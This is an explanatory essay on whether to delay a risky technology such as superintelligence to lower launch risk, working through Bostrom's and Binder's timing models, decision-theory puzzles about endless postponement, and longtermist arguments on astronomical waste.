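# Is it worth delaying a dangerous technology to improve the odds, when some risk will always remain?

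## The argument for delay and the terms it uses

Some technologies could bring great benefits but also carry a chance of irreversible catastrophe the first time people use them in full. Most writers have advanced artificial intelligence in mind, but a new surgical operation or an engineered organism can pose the same problem on a smaller scale. The argument for delay is that people should postpone such a technology when waiting would make the catastrophe much less likely, even though some risk will always remain.

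In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares launching superintelligence (roughly, AI far more capable than any human) to bypass surgery for a patient with advanced coronary artery disease. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months. The risk of a fatal heart attack on any one day is small, but it rises slowly and accumulates over time. Surgery carries a much higher immediate risk of death but offers many healthier years to those who survive it. The patient can also postpone surgery in the hope that a more skilful surgeon becomes available, but the disease continues in the meantime.

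Bostrom offers the patient analogy as a replacement for Russian roulette. *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (Hunt and Yampolskiy, 2023) compared building superintelligence to playing that game "with a live round in almost every chamber". A person can safely refuse to play Russian roulette, and the gun will be just as dangerous next year, so waiting gains nothing. Anyone who accepts the comparison has therefore more or less accepted that the right answer is never to play. Bostrom denies that humanity has a safe option of this kind. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, some 62 million a year, and dangers such as new bioweapons threaten humanity whether or not anyone builds superintelligence.

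The surgery comparison is better on this point, but it is biased toward accepting the risk, because a patient with months to live has little to lose. Every living person is in a similar position, with decades instead of months, but humanity as a whole is not, since births replace deaths. The patient also decides only for themselves. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) objects that Bostrom writes nothing about consent, though Häggström grants that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a blanket ban.

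The question predates the analogy. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, weighed what is lost by delaying advanced technology against the risk of losing humanity's entire future. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguished the danger of remaining in a vulnerable state from the danger of leaving it. Binder (2021), whose work Bostrom cites, built a simple model of the trade-off between these two dangers, and the 2026 paper examines that trade-off from the standpoint of people now alive.

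### The terms

A *launch* is the first full use of the technology, treated for simplicity as a single step that nobody can undo. The launch of a gene drive, a genetic change designed to spread by itself through a wild population, would be its first release outdoors. Real technologies seldom arrive in one step, and Bostrom concedes that superintelligence may come through many gradual advances and deployments, with no single moment of launch. He keeps the single event because it makes the trade-offs easier to see, and he expects them to apply in messier cases too. This assumption is fairly important, because if a technology arrives in small steps that can be reversed, people can learn from failures along the way and have less to settle beforehand.

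*Launch risk* is the probability that launching a technology on a given date causes an irreversible catastrophe. If biologists think a gene drive released next spring has a one in fifty chance of permanently wrecking an ecosystem, the launch risk for next spring is 2%. *Safety progress* is the rate at which launch risk falls while people work on safety. A team that removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year would cut a 20% launch risk to 18% after one year and 16.2% after two.

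The *risk floor* is the lowest launch risk anyone can achieve, however long they wait. Bypass surgery is a rough example. Surgeons have practised it for more than half a century, yet *An In-Hospital Mortality Risk Model for Patients Undergoing Coronary Artery Bypass Grafting* reports that 450 of 21,443 patients (2.1%) died in hospital at large Chinese cardiac centres between 2017 and 2020. Better care might have prevented some of those deaths, so the true floor is probably lower than 2.1%, though it would be surprising if it were zero.

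Waiting has dangers too. A *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens now, given that it has not happened yet. For healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, Bostrom puts the hazard rate of death at 0.05 to 0.08% a year, or five to eight deaths per 10,000 people. A constant hazard rate of 1% a year adds up to about a 10% chance of disaster over ten years and 63% over a century. The *background hazard* is the hazard rate from everything other than the launch, which people bear while they wait. For the heart patient, it is the chance of dying in any given week on the waiting list.

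*State risk* is danger that builds up the longer one stays in a vulnerable condition. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, an entry on a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, uses asteroids as an example. Unless someone can deflect them, one of a certain size is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. *Step risk*, or transition risk, is danger that comes from making a transition, however long one waited before it. For example, an operation by the same surgeon on a patient in the same condition is as dangerous after a month's wait as after a week's. The background hazard is a state risk, and launch risk is a step risk. A state risk gives people some reason to hurry. A step risk, according to the EA Forum entry, creates no presumption for or against postponement. Delay makes a step safer only if somebody does something useful with the time.

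Two further terms concern whose interests matter. On the *person-affecting view*, only the interests of people who already exist count, so human extinction would be bad because it would cut their lives short. On the *impersonal view*, the welfare of everyone who might ever live counts, so extinction would also be bad because it would prevent all later lives. The main background hazard on the person-affecting view is death from old age, while on the impersonal view it is anything that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Bostrom's 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* keeps to the person-affecting view throughout. In a preface to the forum version, he warns that a judgement about the best timing, all things considered, would have to include factors he leaves out.

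Much of the literature compares gambles by their *expected value*: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then add up the results. Suppose, with invented figures, that surgery today has a 10% chance of killing a heart patient and otherwise gives good health for the next twenty years. The expected value of surgery today is then

0.90 × 20 + 0.10 × 0 = 18 healthy years.

The eighteen years is an average. Each patient gets either twenty years or none, and someone who dreads getting none may reasonably want better odds than the calculation suggests.

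### The four premises

With these terms, the argument for delay comes down to four premises.

1. A later launch would carry a substantially lower launch risk.
2. Waiting adds less danger from other sources than it removes from the launch.
3. The benefits that people lose by postponement are worth less than the improved odds.
4. People can carry out the delay, use it well and end it.

If all four are true, one should delay.

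The second and third premises look similar, but the heart patient shows why they have to be separate, since better odds of survival don't settle whether to wait. In a milder case than Bostrom's, a better surgeon will arrive in a year and would cut the risk of the operation from 10% to 4%, while the disease has a 3% chance of killing the patient before then. The first premise holds, and so does the second, because the chance of surviving both the wait and the operation is 0.97 × 0.96, or about 93%, against 90% for surgery today. But a patient who waits has at most nineteen healthy years left out of the twenty, and 0.93 × 19 comes to about 17.7 expected healthy years, slightly less than the 18 that surgery today offers. Waiting is therefore better only if the patient values the year of illness at more than about a third of a healthy year.

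In larger cases the two premises overlap. If a technology could cure cancer, a cancer death during the wait is both part of the background hazard and a lost benefit. It can go under either heading, as long as it is counted only once.

The fourth premise is about practice, because the first three could hold for an ideal delay but not for the one people would actually get. Bostrom lists many ways a pause in AI development could go wrong. For instance, the work might move to less scrupulous developers, or a brief moratorium might become a permanent ban. A patient who postpones surgery to find a better surgeon, but never looks for one, takes on the danger of waiting without any benefit.

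### Why the risk need not be zero

None of these premises requires a launch risk of zero. The first concerns the difference in risk between two dates, so a fall from 20% to 5% satisfies it as well as a fall from 15% to zero. The second and third weigh that difference against what is lost by waiting, and the fourth concerns whether people can manage the wait at all. A risk floor limits the gain from waiting but does not eliminate it.

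Some writers do want near certainty. Hunt and Yampolskiy hold that, with stakes this high, "it is not acceptable to have only probabilistic confidence" that people can control an AI. Yet they also observe that people have only probabilistic confidence even in mathematicians' proofs and engineers' software. Together, these statements rule out a launch at any date. This fits their belief that the problem of controlling a self-improving AI is unsolvable, but they still call for a pause. If nothing people could do during the pause would make the launch acceptable, the first premise is false, and they have a case for abandoning the technology rather than delaying it.

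In practice, a rule that allows launch only when the risk is zero means never launching. If the risk floor is 2%, no date will ever satisfy the rule. The same is true without a floor, because a launch risk of 20% that shrinks by a tenth every year is still about 0.1% after fifty years and never reaches zero. Even if the risk did reach zero, people would have to know that it had. Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, points out in an interview with Andy Fitch for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog that pinning down a risk of one in a hundred might take a thousand trials. Nobody can run that many trials of an event that humanity might not survive once.

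American courts faced a version of this problem in a case about benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia at high exposures. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration presumed that no exposure to a carcinogen was safe, so it cut the permitted level in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1, the lowest level it judged feasible for industry. The U.S. Supreme Court struck the rule down in 1980. The lead opinion held that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", and that the agency first had to find a significant risk that a change in practices could reduce. The justices were interpreting a workplace statute, and they put the burden of proof on the regulator. Many people, including Hunt and Yampolskiy, would put it on the developer when a technology might kill everyone. Still, the case is a decent precedent for the narrower point that people can seriously demand safety without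 demanding zero risk.

Never launching is usually unsafe, because the dangers the technology could have removed remain. These are state risks, so they accumulate over time. With a constant background hazard of only 0.1% a year, the chance of disaster over a thousand years is about 63%. People may find other ways to reduce the background hazard, which would make never launching much more attractive. Ord, who has spent years studying threats to humanity's survival, tells Fitch that he sees the present period as a narrow ledge people have to walk along, rather than a cliff they can pull back from. He also worries that institutions that take to heart the idea that humanity can never fail, even once, might overreach and diminish its potential in a different way.

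### Now, later or never

That leaves three possible verdicts, all of which appear in the tables of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*: launch as soon as possible, wait for a stated time, or never launch. Launching as soon as possible is right when the gamble is already worth taking and waiting would improve the odds too little to justify the delay. Never launching is right when the launch risk, even at its lowest, outweighs everything a launch could bring, including protection from the background hazard.

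The four premises show only that "later" is better than "now". Someone could accept all four and still think "never" is better than both, just as a patient might agree that next year's surgeon will be better but still decline the operation. If the first premise is false, "later" has no safety advantage, and the choice is between "now" and "never".

"Later" also needs a rule for when to stop waiting. The rule has to compare the danger that another year would remove with what would be lost by waiting that year. It may also need to allow for option value, the extra value of keeping an irreversible choice open while more information arrives. Without such a rule, a delay turns into "never" although nobody has argued for "never". "Later" and "never" are easy to confuse in public debate. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue for a global ban on advanced AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone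 Dies* (2025), propose a treaty of unlimited duration. But Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after what he presumes would be a very long delay. If he reads them correctly, their verdict is "later", though many people now alive would die before the delay ended.

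## When another year of waiting is worth it

Anyone who argues for launching later needs a rule for when to stop waiting, and Binder's 2021 model gives a simple one. It is about superintelligence, but its mathematics would apply just as well to other technologies, such as a gene drive. The model counts only the chance that people eventually launch successfully, so it tests the first two of the four premises together and leaves out the third, about lost benefits.

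### Deriving the rule

Suppose people plan to launch after t years. They first have to get through the wait, and then the launch itself must not cause a catastrophe. If the background hazard is a constant d per year, the chance of getting through t years is e^(−dt), where e is the constant 2.718. If the launch risk at that date is P(t), the launch succeeds with probability 1 − P(t). Multiplying the two gives the chance of a good outcome:

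V(t) = e^(−dt) × (1 − P(t)).

As the wait lengthens, the first factor shrinks and the second grows. Differentiating V shows which effect is winning at any moment:

V′(t) = e^(−dt) × [−P′(t) − d(1 − P(t))].

P′(t) is the rate at which launch risk changes. It is negative while the technology is getting safer, so −P′(t) is the speed at which the risk falls. Since e^(−dt) is always positive, V rises whenever the expression in square brackets is positive, which means that a little more waiting helps if

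−P′(t) > d(1 − P(t)).

The left side is the danger that safety work removes from the launch, and the right side is the danger that waiting adds. The background hazard is multiplied by 1 − P(t), the launch's chance of success, because a disaster during the wait destroys only that chance. If the launch would fail half the time anyway, an earlier disaster takes away a one-in-two chance of a good outcome.

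Dividing both sides by 1 − P(t) gives the rule as Bostrom summarises it, that the best date comes when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. "Safety" here means the chance of a successful launch. A team may remove a tenth of the remaining launch risk every year. But once that risk is 0.5%, a tenth of it is only 0.05 percentage points, so the chance of success grows by about 0.05% a year. If the background hazard is 0.1% a year, waiting is no longer worthwhile, even though the team is still removing the same fraction of the remaining risk each year.

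The rule becomes more concrete if launch risk falls exponentially, losing the same fraction of itself each year. Then P(t) = P₀e^(−rt), where P₀ is the starting risk and r is the rate of safety progress. The speed of the fall is rP, so waiting helps as long as

rP > d(1 − P).

Moving the terms that contain P to one side gives (d + r)P > d. People should therefore wait while the launch risk is above

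P* = d / (d + r)

and launch when it reaches that threshold. If the risk is already below it, they should launch at once.

### A worked example

Take a technology with a launch risk of 50% today and a background hazard of 0.1% a year, and suppose that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining launch risk each year. These figures are only illustrative. A yearly cut of 10% corresponds to r = 0.105, slightly more than 0.1 because the formula treats the fall as continuous. The threshold is

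0.001 / (0.001 + 0.105) = 0.0094, or about 0.9%.

The launch risk takes ln(0.5 / 0.0094) / 0.105, or about 38 years, to fall that far.

| Years waited | Chance of getting through the wait | Launch risk | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 17.4% | 81.7% |
| 20 | 98.0% | 6.1% | 92.1% |
| 30 | 97.0% | 2.1% | 95.0% |
| 38 | 96.3% | 0.9% | 95.4% |
| 50 | 95.1% | 0.3% | 94.9% |
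| 100 | 90.5% | 0.001% | 90.5% |

The first year of waiting is well worth it, because it removes 5 percentage points of launch risk and adds only about 0.05 points of risk from other dangers. By the thirty-eighth year the two are almost equal, with 0.101 points removed and 0.099 added. In the thirty-ninth year safety work removes only 0.091 points, which is less than the risk added by waiting, so the extra year is no longer worth it.

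At the best launch date, most of the danger comes from the wait. Over 38 years, the background hazard adds up to a 3.7% chance of disaster, about four times the launch risk that people accept at the end. The plan's total failure rate is therefore close to 5%, even though the launch risk alone is below 1%.

The chance of a good outcome is also quite flat around its peak. Any date between 30 and 50 years comes within about half a percentage point of the best one, so people do not have to find the exact year. Large mistakes are more serious, and in this example it is worse to be much too early than much too late. Launching after ten years gives up nearly 14 points, while waiting a full century gives up about 5. (Half a point is still a lot if the stake is the whole future of humanity, but it is small next to the other uncertainties.)

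### Why the starting risk drops out

The starting risk P₀ affects how long people should wait, but it does not appear in the threshold, so it does not change the risk they should accept at launch. With the same rates of progress and background hazard, they should wait about 22 years if the risk starts at 10% and about 43 years if it starts at 90%, launching in both cases when the risk has fallen to 0.9%.

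How far the risk has already fallen doesn't affect whether another year of waiting is worth it. Once the launch risk is down to 2%, another year of work removes about 0.2 points, whether the risk began at 10% or at 90%. So people who recalculate the plan as they go will keep getting the same launch date. After ten years of the worked example, the launch risk is 17.4% and the formula gives another 28 years of waiting, which is what remained of the original 38.

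Two people who disagree about today's risk could therefore agree on a launch threshold, provided they agreed about the background hazard and the rate of safety progress. They might still disagree about whether the technology had reached it. But in this example, each halving of the starting risk shortens the wait by only 6.6 years, so even a large disagreement about today's risk changes the launch date fairly modestly.

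The background hazard matters more for the threshold. If it were 1% a year instead of 0.1%, people should launch once the launch risk falls to 8.7%, after about 17 years. For this reason, a government that faces more danger than humanity as a whole would accept more launch risk, and so would people who count their own deaths from old age in the background hazard.

### Adding a risk floor

In the exponential version, launch risk eventually falls as close to zero as anyone likes. If the technology has a risk floor, the formula needs a small extension, which is this report's own and not Binder's. Call the floor f, and suppose that safety work removes a constant fraction of whatever risk lies above it:

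P(t) = f + (P₀ − f)e^(−rt).

The speed of the fall is now r(P − f), because work can reduce only the part of the risk above the floor. Setting this equal to d(1 − P) gives a new threshold:

P* = (d + rf) / (d + r).

With a floor of 5% and the other figures as before, the threshold is (0.001 + 0.0053) / 0.106, or about 5.9%. The launch risk falls to that level after about 37 years. The floor raises the risk that people accept more than sixfold but shortens the wait by only about half a year.

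This seems odd at first, since one might expect people to wait much longer for a technology that stays so dangerous. But they will run the 5% risk on whatever day they launch, so postponing the launch does nothing to avoid it. Only the removable risk, the part above the floor, can affect the timing. Rearranging the threshold makes this visible:

P* − f = (1 − f) × d / (d + r).

People launch when the removable risk falls to 0.94% if all risk can be removed, or to 0.89% if a 5% risk will always remain. This permanent risk has two small effects on the launch date, which partly cancel. It leaves 45 points of removable risk to work through instead of 50, which saves a year. It also limits the chance of success to 95%, so a disaster during the wait destroys slightly less, which makes it worth waiting half a year longer.

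The floor on risk lowers the chance of a good outcome at the best date from 95.4% to 90.7%. The case for delay remains strong, because a launch today would have only a 50% chance of success. A high floor may be a reason to give up the technology, but it is not in itself a reason to wait longer.

### Slow and fast safety progress

If safety work achieves nothing, r is zero and the threshold is d/d, or 100%. Under the model, it is then best to launch at once at any risk short of certain catastrophe. Waiting gains nothing, as when the heart patient delays surgery without looking for a better surgeon. Launching at such high risk is justified by a strong assumption about the alternative, discussed below, but the advice against waiting holds more generally.

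Very fast progress also leads to an early launch, because the launch risk quickly falls to the threshold, even though the threshold is then close to zero. Waits are longest at intermediate rates of progress, as the next table shows for a starting risk of 50% and a background hazard of 0.1% a year.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Launch when risk reaches | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | almost none |
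| 0.5% | 17% | 220 years |
| 1% | 9% | 170 years |
| 10% | 0.9% | 38 years |
| 50% | 0.14% | 8 years |
| 90% | 0.04% | 3 years |

Bostrom finds the same pattern in a model that counts expected years of life for people now alive, though the waits in his model are mostly much shorter.

The table also shows that slow progress in safety research can justify either a longer wait or no wait at all. If progress falls from 10% to 1% a year, the best wait grows from 38 years to 170. At 0.1%, waiting is no longer worth it. Anyone arguing from slow progress therefore has to specify both the rate of progress and the background hazard it is compared with.

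### When no date is best

In the remaining limiting case, there is no background hazard. If d is zero, the threshold is also zero, and a launch risk that falls exponentially never reaches it. The chance of a good outcome is then 1 − P(t), which keeps rising, so waiting another year is always slightly better and no best date exists. A risk floor does not change this, because the risk keeps falling towards the floor without reaching it.

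The philosopher John Pollock described a situation like this in a puzzle published in the journal *Noûs* in 1983. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints it. Ordinary fine wine improves for some years and then goes bad, but EverBetter Wine keeps improving forever. Whichever evening its owner chooses to drink it, the wine would have been better the next evening. Yet an owner who always waits for a better evening never drinks the wine, which is worse than drinking it on any given evening.

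The puzzle shows that comparing today with tomorrow is not enough. Each postponement is an improvement, but always postponing gives the worst result available. In the same way, a safety team could correctly show every year that one more year would make the launch safer, and the technology would never be used.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, discuss a puzzle similar to the wine one. A man in Purgatory may spend a day in Hell in return for two days in Heaven. He accepts, but every evening, before he can collect, God offers him the same bargain again. He accepts each time and so spends eternity in Hell. They say his first mistake is to judge each offer without considering which later offers he will accept. Likewise, a wine owner who expects to go on postponing for ever should compare drinking tonight with never drinking, rather than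 with drinking tomorrow, and so should open the bottle.

If the owner can make a plan and keep to it, there is still no best plan, but some plans are plainly better than others. Where the possible value has an upper limit, Arntzenius and colleagues suggest a vague guideline of picking a number large enough to come close to the limit. This suits the launch problem, since the chance of success cannot exceed 100%. In the worked example without background hazard, waiting 50 years leaves a launch risk of 0.26%, and waiting 100 years leaves about one chance in 75,000. Waiting 100 years is no better than waiting 101, but it would be a perfectly sensible choice. Pollock's *Against Optimality* later reached a similar conclusion about planning in general. People can almost always improve a plan by adding something to it, so if only the best possible plan were rational, it would usually be irrational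 to adopt any plan.

Keeping to the plan is harder, because when the chosen evening comes, the next one will still look better. Arntzenius and colleagues illustrate this with an apple that Satan has cut into infinitely many pieces. Eve may eat any finite number of them, but God will expel her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. Whatever else she takes, one more piece leaves her better off. If she can bind herself in advance, she can take a million pieces and stop. If she cannot, and believes that taking one piece has no influence on her later choices, they conclude that rationality requires her to take every piece and so lose the Garden. They blame this on her inability to bind herself rather than on decision theory. In *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), Meacham rejects this defence and argues that such disasters may count against a decision rule. The dispute makes little difference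 to anyone planning a delay, since a binding commitment would save Eve on either account.

A body in charge of a launch could keep postponing it indefinitely, even when there is a best date to launch. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to go in but balks at the cold water. Each time the launch date arrives, the people in charge think "not today" and set another. He expects competition to prevent this where several groups could launch, and worries more about a single dominant actor or an international body with wide discretion over timing.

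Any positive background hazard, however small, removes the theoretical problem, because the gain from another year of waiting eventually becomes smaller than the danger of living through that year. In the worked example, cutting the hazard from 0.1% to 0.01% a year lengthens the best wait from 38 years to about 60, and each further tenfold cut adds another 22 years. So the best wait is extremely long only if the background hazard is extraordinarily low or safety progress is slow. The EverBetter problem is most serious when people believe that waiting is completely safe.

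### What the model takes for granted

Binder's model gives a successful launch in 38 years the same value as one tomorrow, although people would go without its benefits in the meantime. If each year of delay lost 1% of the value of success, this would act like an extra 1% of background hazard, raising the threshold in the worked example from 0.9% to about 9.5% and cutting the wait from 38 years to 16. Waiting could also make success more valuable, for instance by giving people time to decide how to share the benefits. If that improvement were worth 0.1% a year indefinitely, it would exactly cancel the background hazard, and once again no date would be best.

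The model also assumes that any catastrophe destroys everything at stake. If a failed launch destroyed only half, while a background disaster still destroyed everything, people should accept twice the launch risk, about 1.9%, and launch 6.6 years earlier. Bostrom makes a related point about his own calculations, in which the launch risk can stand for the expected share of people who die. He notes that a misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals conflict with ours) is far from certain to kill everyone, so the tolerable probability of misalignment could be higher than the tolerable probability of extinction. Outcomes worse than extinction would justify a longer wait. If failure were twice as bad as losing everything, the acceptable launch risk would halve and the wait would lengthen by 6.6 years.

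A third assumption, that the background hazard stays constant for ever, is the main reason the model rules out never launching. Under a constant hazard, however small, disaster is eventually certain, so any gamble is better than never launching. Even with a risk floor of 90%, launching eventually is still best in the model, at a launch risk of just over 90%. That is hard to accept, and it depends on dangers that may lie many centuries ahead. Suppose instead that the background hazard fades, so that the total chance of disaster from all future dangers is only 10%, and that life without the technology would be about as good as life with it. Then a launch with a risk above 10% is never worth making. The model is much more reliable for choosing between this decade and the next than as an argument against abandoning a technology.

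The simple threshold also requires steady progress. If safety improves in jumps, comparing one year with the next can lead to a very bad decision. Suppose the launch risk will stay at 20% for ten years, until a new testing method cuts it to 2%. Next year brings no improvement, so following the year-by-year rule would mean launching now, with an 80% chance of success. Waiting for the new method would give a 97% chance, even after a background hazard of 0.1% a year. People who expect a breakthrough have to compare whole plans, which they can still do with the formula for V(t).

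The most important assumption in practice is probably that people know the launch risk and how fast it is falling. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses a version of Binder's condition in an economic model of AI development and points out that nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes. Gan considers a regulator who promises both to keep the monthly danger from AI below a ceiling and to limit the delay. In a scenario based on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, safety research has to cut the danger from the final model by a factor of about 57. Even if an AI company devoted all its computing power to safety, this would take at least 17 months at the estimated rate of progress, and the deadline allows 30. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as estimated, no policy could keep both promises.

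The effect of being wrong about the rate depends on the stopping rule. In the worked example, people might expect safety work to remove 10% of the remaining risk each year when it really removes 1%.

- If they fix the launch date at 38 years, they launch at a risk of 34%, and their overall chance of a good outcome is about 63%.
- If they fix the threshold at 0.9%, they wait almost 400 years, and the accumulated background hazard brings their chance down to about 67%.
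- If they notice the slow progress early and recalculate, they launch after 170 years at a risk of 9%, and their chance is about 77%.

Setting a fixed launch date prevents an endless wait but leaves people with whatever risk remains, while waiting until the risk falls below a fixed threshold limits that risk but could delay the launch indefinitely. The best rule here is to commit in advance to a date and an acceptable level of risk, but allow both to change as people measure progress. However, people could also use that flexibility to make excuses for putting off the launch.

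Recalculating is possible only because people learn while they wait, but Binder's model leaves out learning and treats the whole future path of launch risk as known on the first day. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models learning and safety work together. A technology may be good or bad, nobody knows which at the start, and a bad one can turn good as people find ways to reduce its harms. In this model, waiting has two separate benefits, since it reveals more about the danger and gives people time to reduce it. Binder's rule counts only the second, so it can recommend launching too early when a few more years would show whether the technology was dangerous at all.

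## If future generations count: why small gains in safety can justify long delays

Binder's model leaves out the third premise, that the benefits people lose by waiting are worth less than the improved odds. *Astronomical Waste* gives the standard argument for this premise on the impersonal view. Bostrom starts with a calculation that seems to be a reason to hurry.

### From haste to caution

Most of the energy from stars now goes unused. A civilisation that spread through space could use it to support people, so every year of delay loses lives that could have been lived. Bostrom estimates the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which he takes to have about 10¹³ stars. If each star could support ten billion people living for a century, each second of delay would prevent more than ten trillion lives. If computers could run human minds, the figure would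 be far higher. He supposes that the resources around one star could power 10⁴² operations a second and that a brain needs about 10¹⁷. The supercluster could then hold 10³⁸ minds at once, and each second of delay would prevent roughly 10²⁹ lives.

On these figures, settling space one second sooner would do more good than almost any charity. But speed is not the only thing that affects how many people eventually live. Bostrom's argument for putting safety first has four premises:

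- The future could be extremely long, because galaxies last for billions of years.
- Future lives are worth living, their value adds up, and it doesn't shrink with distance in time.
- A delay costs only a thin slice of that future, because any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades.
- An existential catastrophe, which destroys intelligent life from Earth or permanently ruins its prospects, costs all or nearly all of it.

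Bostrom concludes that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. The paper gives no working beyond the lifespan of galaxies, but the arithmetic is short. If the future lasts T years and each year is equally valuable, a delay of D years loses a fraction D/T of it. One percentage point of risk is worth 1% of the whole, so the two are equal when

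D = 0.01 × T = 0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 10,000,000 years.

The justified delay is longer if success is uncertain to begin with, because waiting then gives up part of a future that people might never have had. Raising the chance of success from 80% to 81% would justify a delay of about 12 million years. If the future would last several billion years, the justified delay is proportionally longer.

The number of future lives doesn't affect this result, because it multiplies the losses from delay and from catastrophe equally. A future with a trillion times fewer people would give the same ten million years; only the length of the future matters. Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* gives reference points for that length: a typical species lasts about a million years, ours has already lasted 300,000, and Earth will stay habitable for roughly another billion.

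| Length of the future | Delay worth one percentage point |
|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 10 years |
| 700,000 years (the rest of a typical species' span) | 7,000 years |
| 1 billion years (Earth's remaining habitable time) | 10 million years |

Reducing the risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of at most ten million years, and achieving that reduction doesn't take nearly that long. In the previous section's worked example, launch risk falls from 50% to below 1% in under four decades.

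The calculation also leaves out the risk of waiting. If the background risk of existential catastrophe is 0.1% a year, ten years of waiting adds about one percentage point of risk, so cutting launch risk by one point justifies only about a decade of delay, however long the future might be. To justify ten million years, the background risk would have to be far below one in a billion a year. Bostrom advises utilitarians to "Minimize existential risk!", which covers the risks of waiting as well as those of launching. That advice favours delay only if delay lowers the total risk, and in some economic models faster growth lowers it instead.

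### The physical limit on patience

Even a perfectly safe delay would have a downside, because the part of the universe that people could ever reach is shrinking. On the standard cosmological model, space is expanding at an accelerating rate. A spacecraft that left today, even at nearly the speed of light, could never reach a galaxy now more than 16.5 billion light years away, because the distance would grow too quickly. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that this limit shrinks by about one light year a year. About three of the roughly 20 billion reachable galaxies pass out of reach each year.

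| Length of the wait | Share of those galaxies still within reach |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 99.98% |
| 10 million years | 99.8% |
| 100 million years | 98% |
| 1 billion years | 80% |
| 10 billion years | 20% |

Each year of delay loses about three galaxies, which is only about one part in five billion of those humanity could reach. Ord uses this figure in *The Precipice* to reject "a grand strategy of haste". If a year's delay improves humanity's chance of success by more than one part in five billion, the delay is worth the lost galaxies. Losing 1% of them would take about 50 million years. The proportions are much the same for any travel speed above about 2% of the speed of light.

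Ord's figure depends on the universe's expansion continuing to accelerate, which he says is well supported but not settled. A cruder argument by Christiano (2013), cited in the EA Forum's entry on astronomical waste, also implies that little is lost each year. He argues that since the universe has existed for roughly ten billion years, we shouldn't expect cosmic processes to destroy more than about one part in ten billion of its value annually.

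This small loss is enough to solve the EverBetter problem. If cosmic expansion causes the only loss from waiting, the best launch date in the worked example is about 184 years from now, when the launch risk would be roughly two in a billion. So even with the whole reachable universe at stake and no other dangers, steady safety progress would justify a delay of centuries rather than millions of years.

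### If later dangers remain high

A successful launch does not guarantee a billion-year future. If other dangers persist, humanity may survive this technology only to be destroyed by the next one. David Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, turns this into an objection to the idea that preventing extinction has astronomical value. In his simplest model, every century has the same value v and the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

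v × (1 − r) / r.

Thorstad uses a risk of 20% a century to represent pessimistic estimates. At that level, the future is worth only four centuries, compared with almost a thousand at 0.1%.

In this model, cutting the present century's risk by f is worth f × v / r, where v is the value of a century and r is the risk per century. If r is 20%, a cut of one percentage point is worth five years. If r is 0.1%, the same cut is worth 1,000 years. It reaches Bostrom's ten million years only if r is one in ten million. So the more worried people are about humanity's survival, the weaker their grounds for saying that a small gain in safety justifies an immense delay, unless they expect the danger to pass.

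Thorstad also tries letting the value of each century grow. If it grows with the square of time, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 4.5 times the value of the present century when the risk is 20%, but nearly 50,000 times when it is 0.2%. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a forum version of Thorstad's argument, instead expects the value per century to rise very quickly and then level off at more than a billion times its present level. Survival would then be enormously important even if civilisation lasted only a few more centuries. This strengthens the case for delay much less, because once value has levelled off, a richer future raises the value of each lost year in the same proportion, so a long delay is still justified only if the future is long.

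The better reply is that risk may be high now but low later, which Thorstad calls the *time of perils* hypothesis. He compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. The danger lasts a weekend for one and a year for the other, and either can expect a long and happy life if they survive it. The first should try hard to survive. The second is almost certain to die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

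Reducing risk now is worth much more if the perilous period is short. Suppose the risk is 20% a century during that period and 0.1% a century afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is worth as much as 16 centuries as valuable as this one if the period lasts two centuries, but less than half a century if it lasts twenty.

Thorstad doubts that the danger will fall so far so soon. Greater wisdom and international unity might help, but he sees no reason to expect them to cut risk by several orders of magnitude. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids but, at least at first, would do little to protect them from engineered diseases or a hostile superintelligence. However, he sets aside the possibility that AI itself ends the perilous period, for instance by putting civilisation under a single system able to manage all other risks. This possibility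 is crucial for superintelligence, because launching it might itself make later centuries safe. The objection is therefore much stronger against long delays for a technology such as a gene drive, which would leave most other dangers unchanged.

### Whether the safety lasts

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that advocates of risk reduction often confuse lowering risk today with lowering it over the whole future. To have even a one in a hundred million chance of surviving for a billion years, humanity would need to keep its risk below about two in a million per century, and making one century safer would not achieve that.

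Thorstad illustrates the difference with a published estimate for a $250 billion programme that reduces biological risk by 1%. On one set of assumptions, the programme saves a year of life for between 12.5 cents and $5. If humanity also faces a total existential risk of 20% a century, most of the future people the programme would protect from a biological disaster will never exist anyway, and the cost rises to between $50 and $200. If the programme reduces the risk for only one century instead of for ever, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100.

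Unlike biological risk, the risk from a launch arises only once, so people who survive it never face that particular danger again. The safety gained by waiting therefore lasts, but it doesn't automatically carry over to the next dangerous technology. Reducing the launch risk by one percentage point is worth a ten-million-year delay only if what follows the launch is also extraordinarily safe.

### Whether possible lives add up

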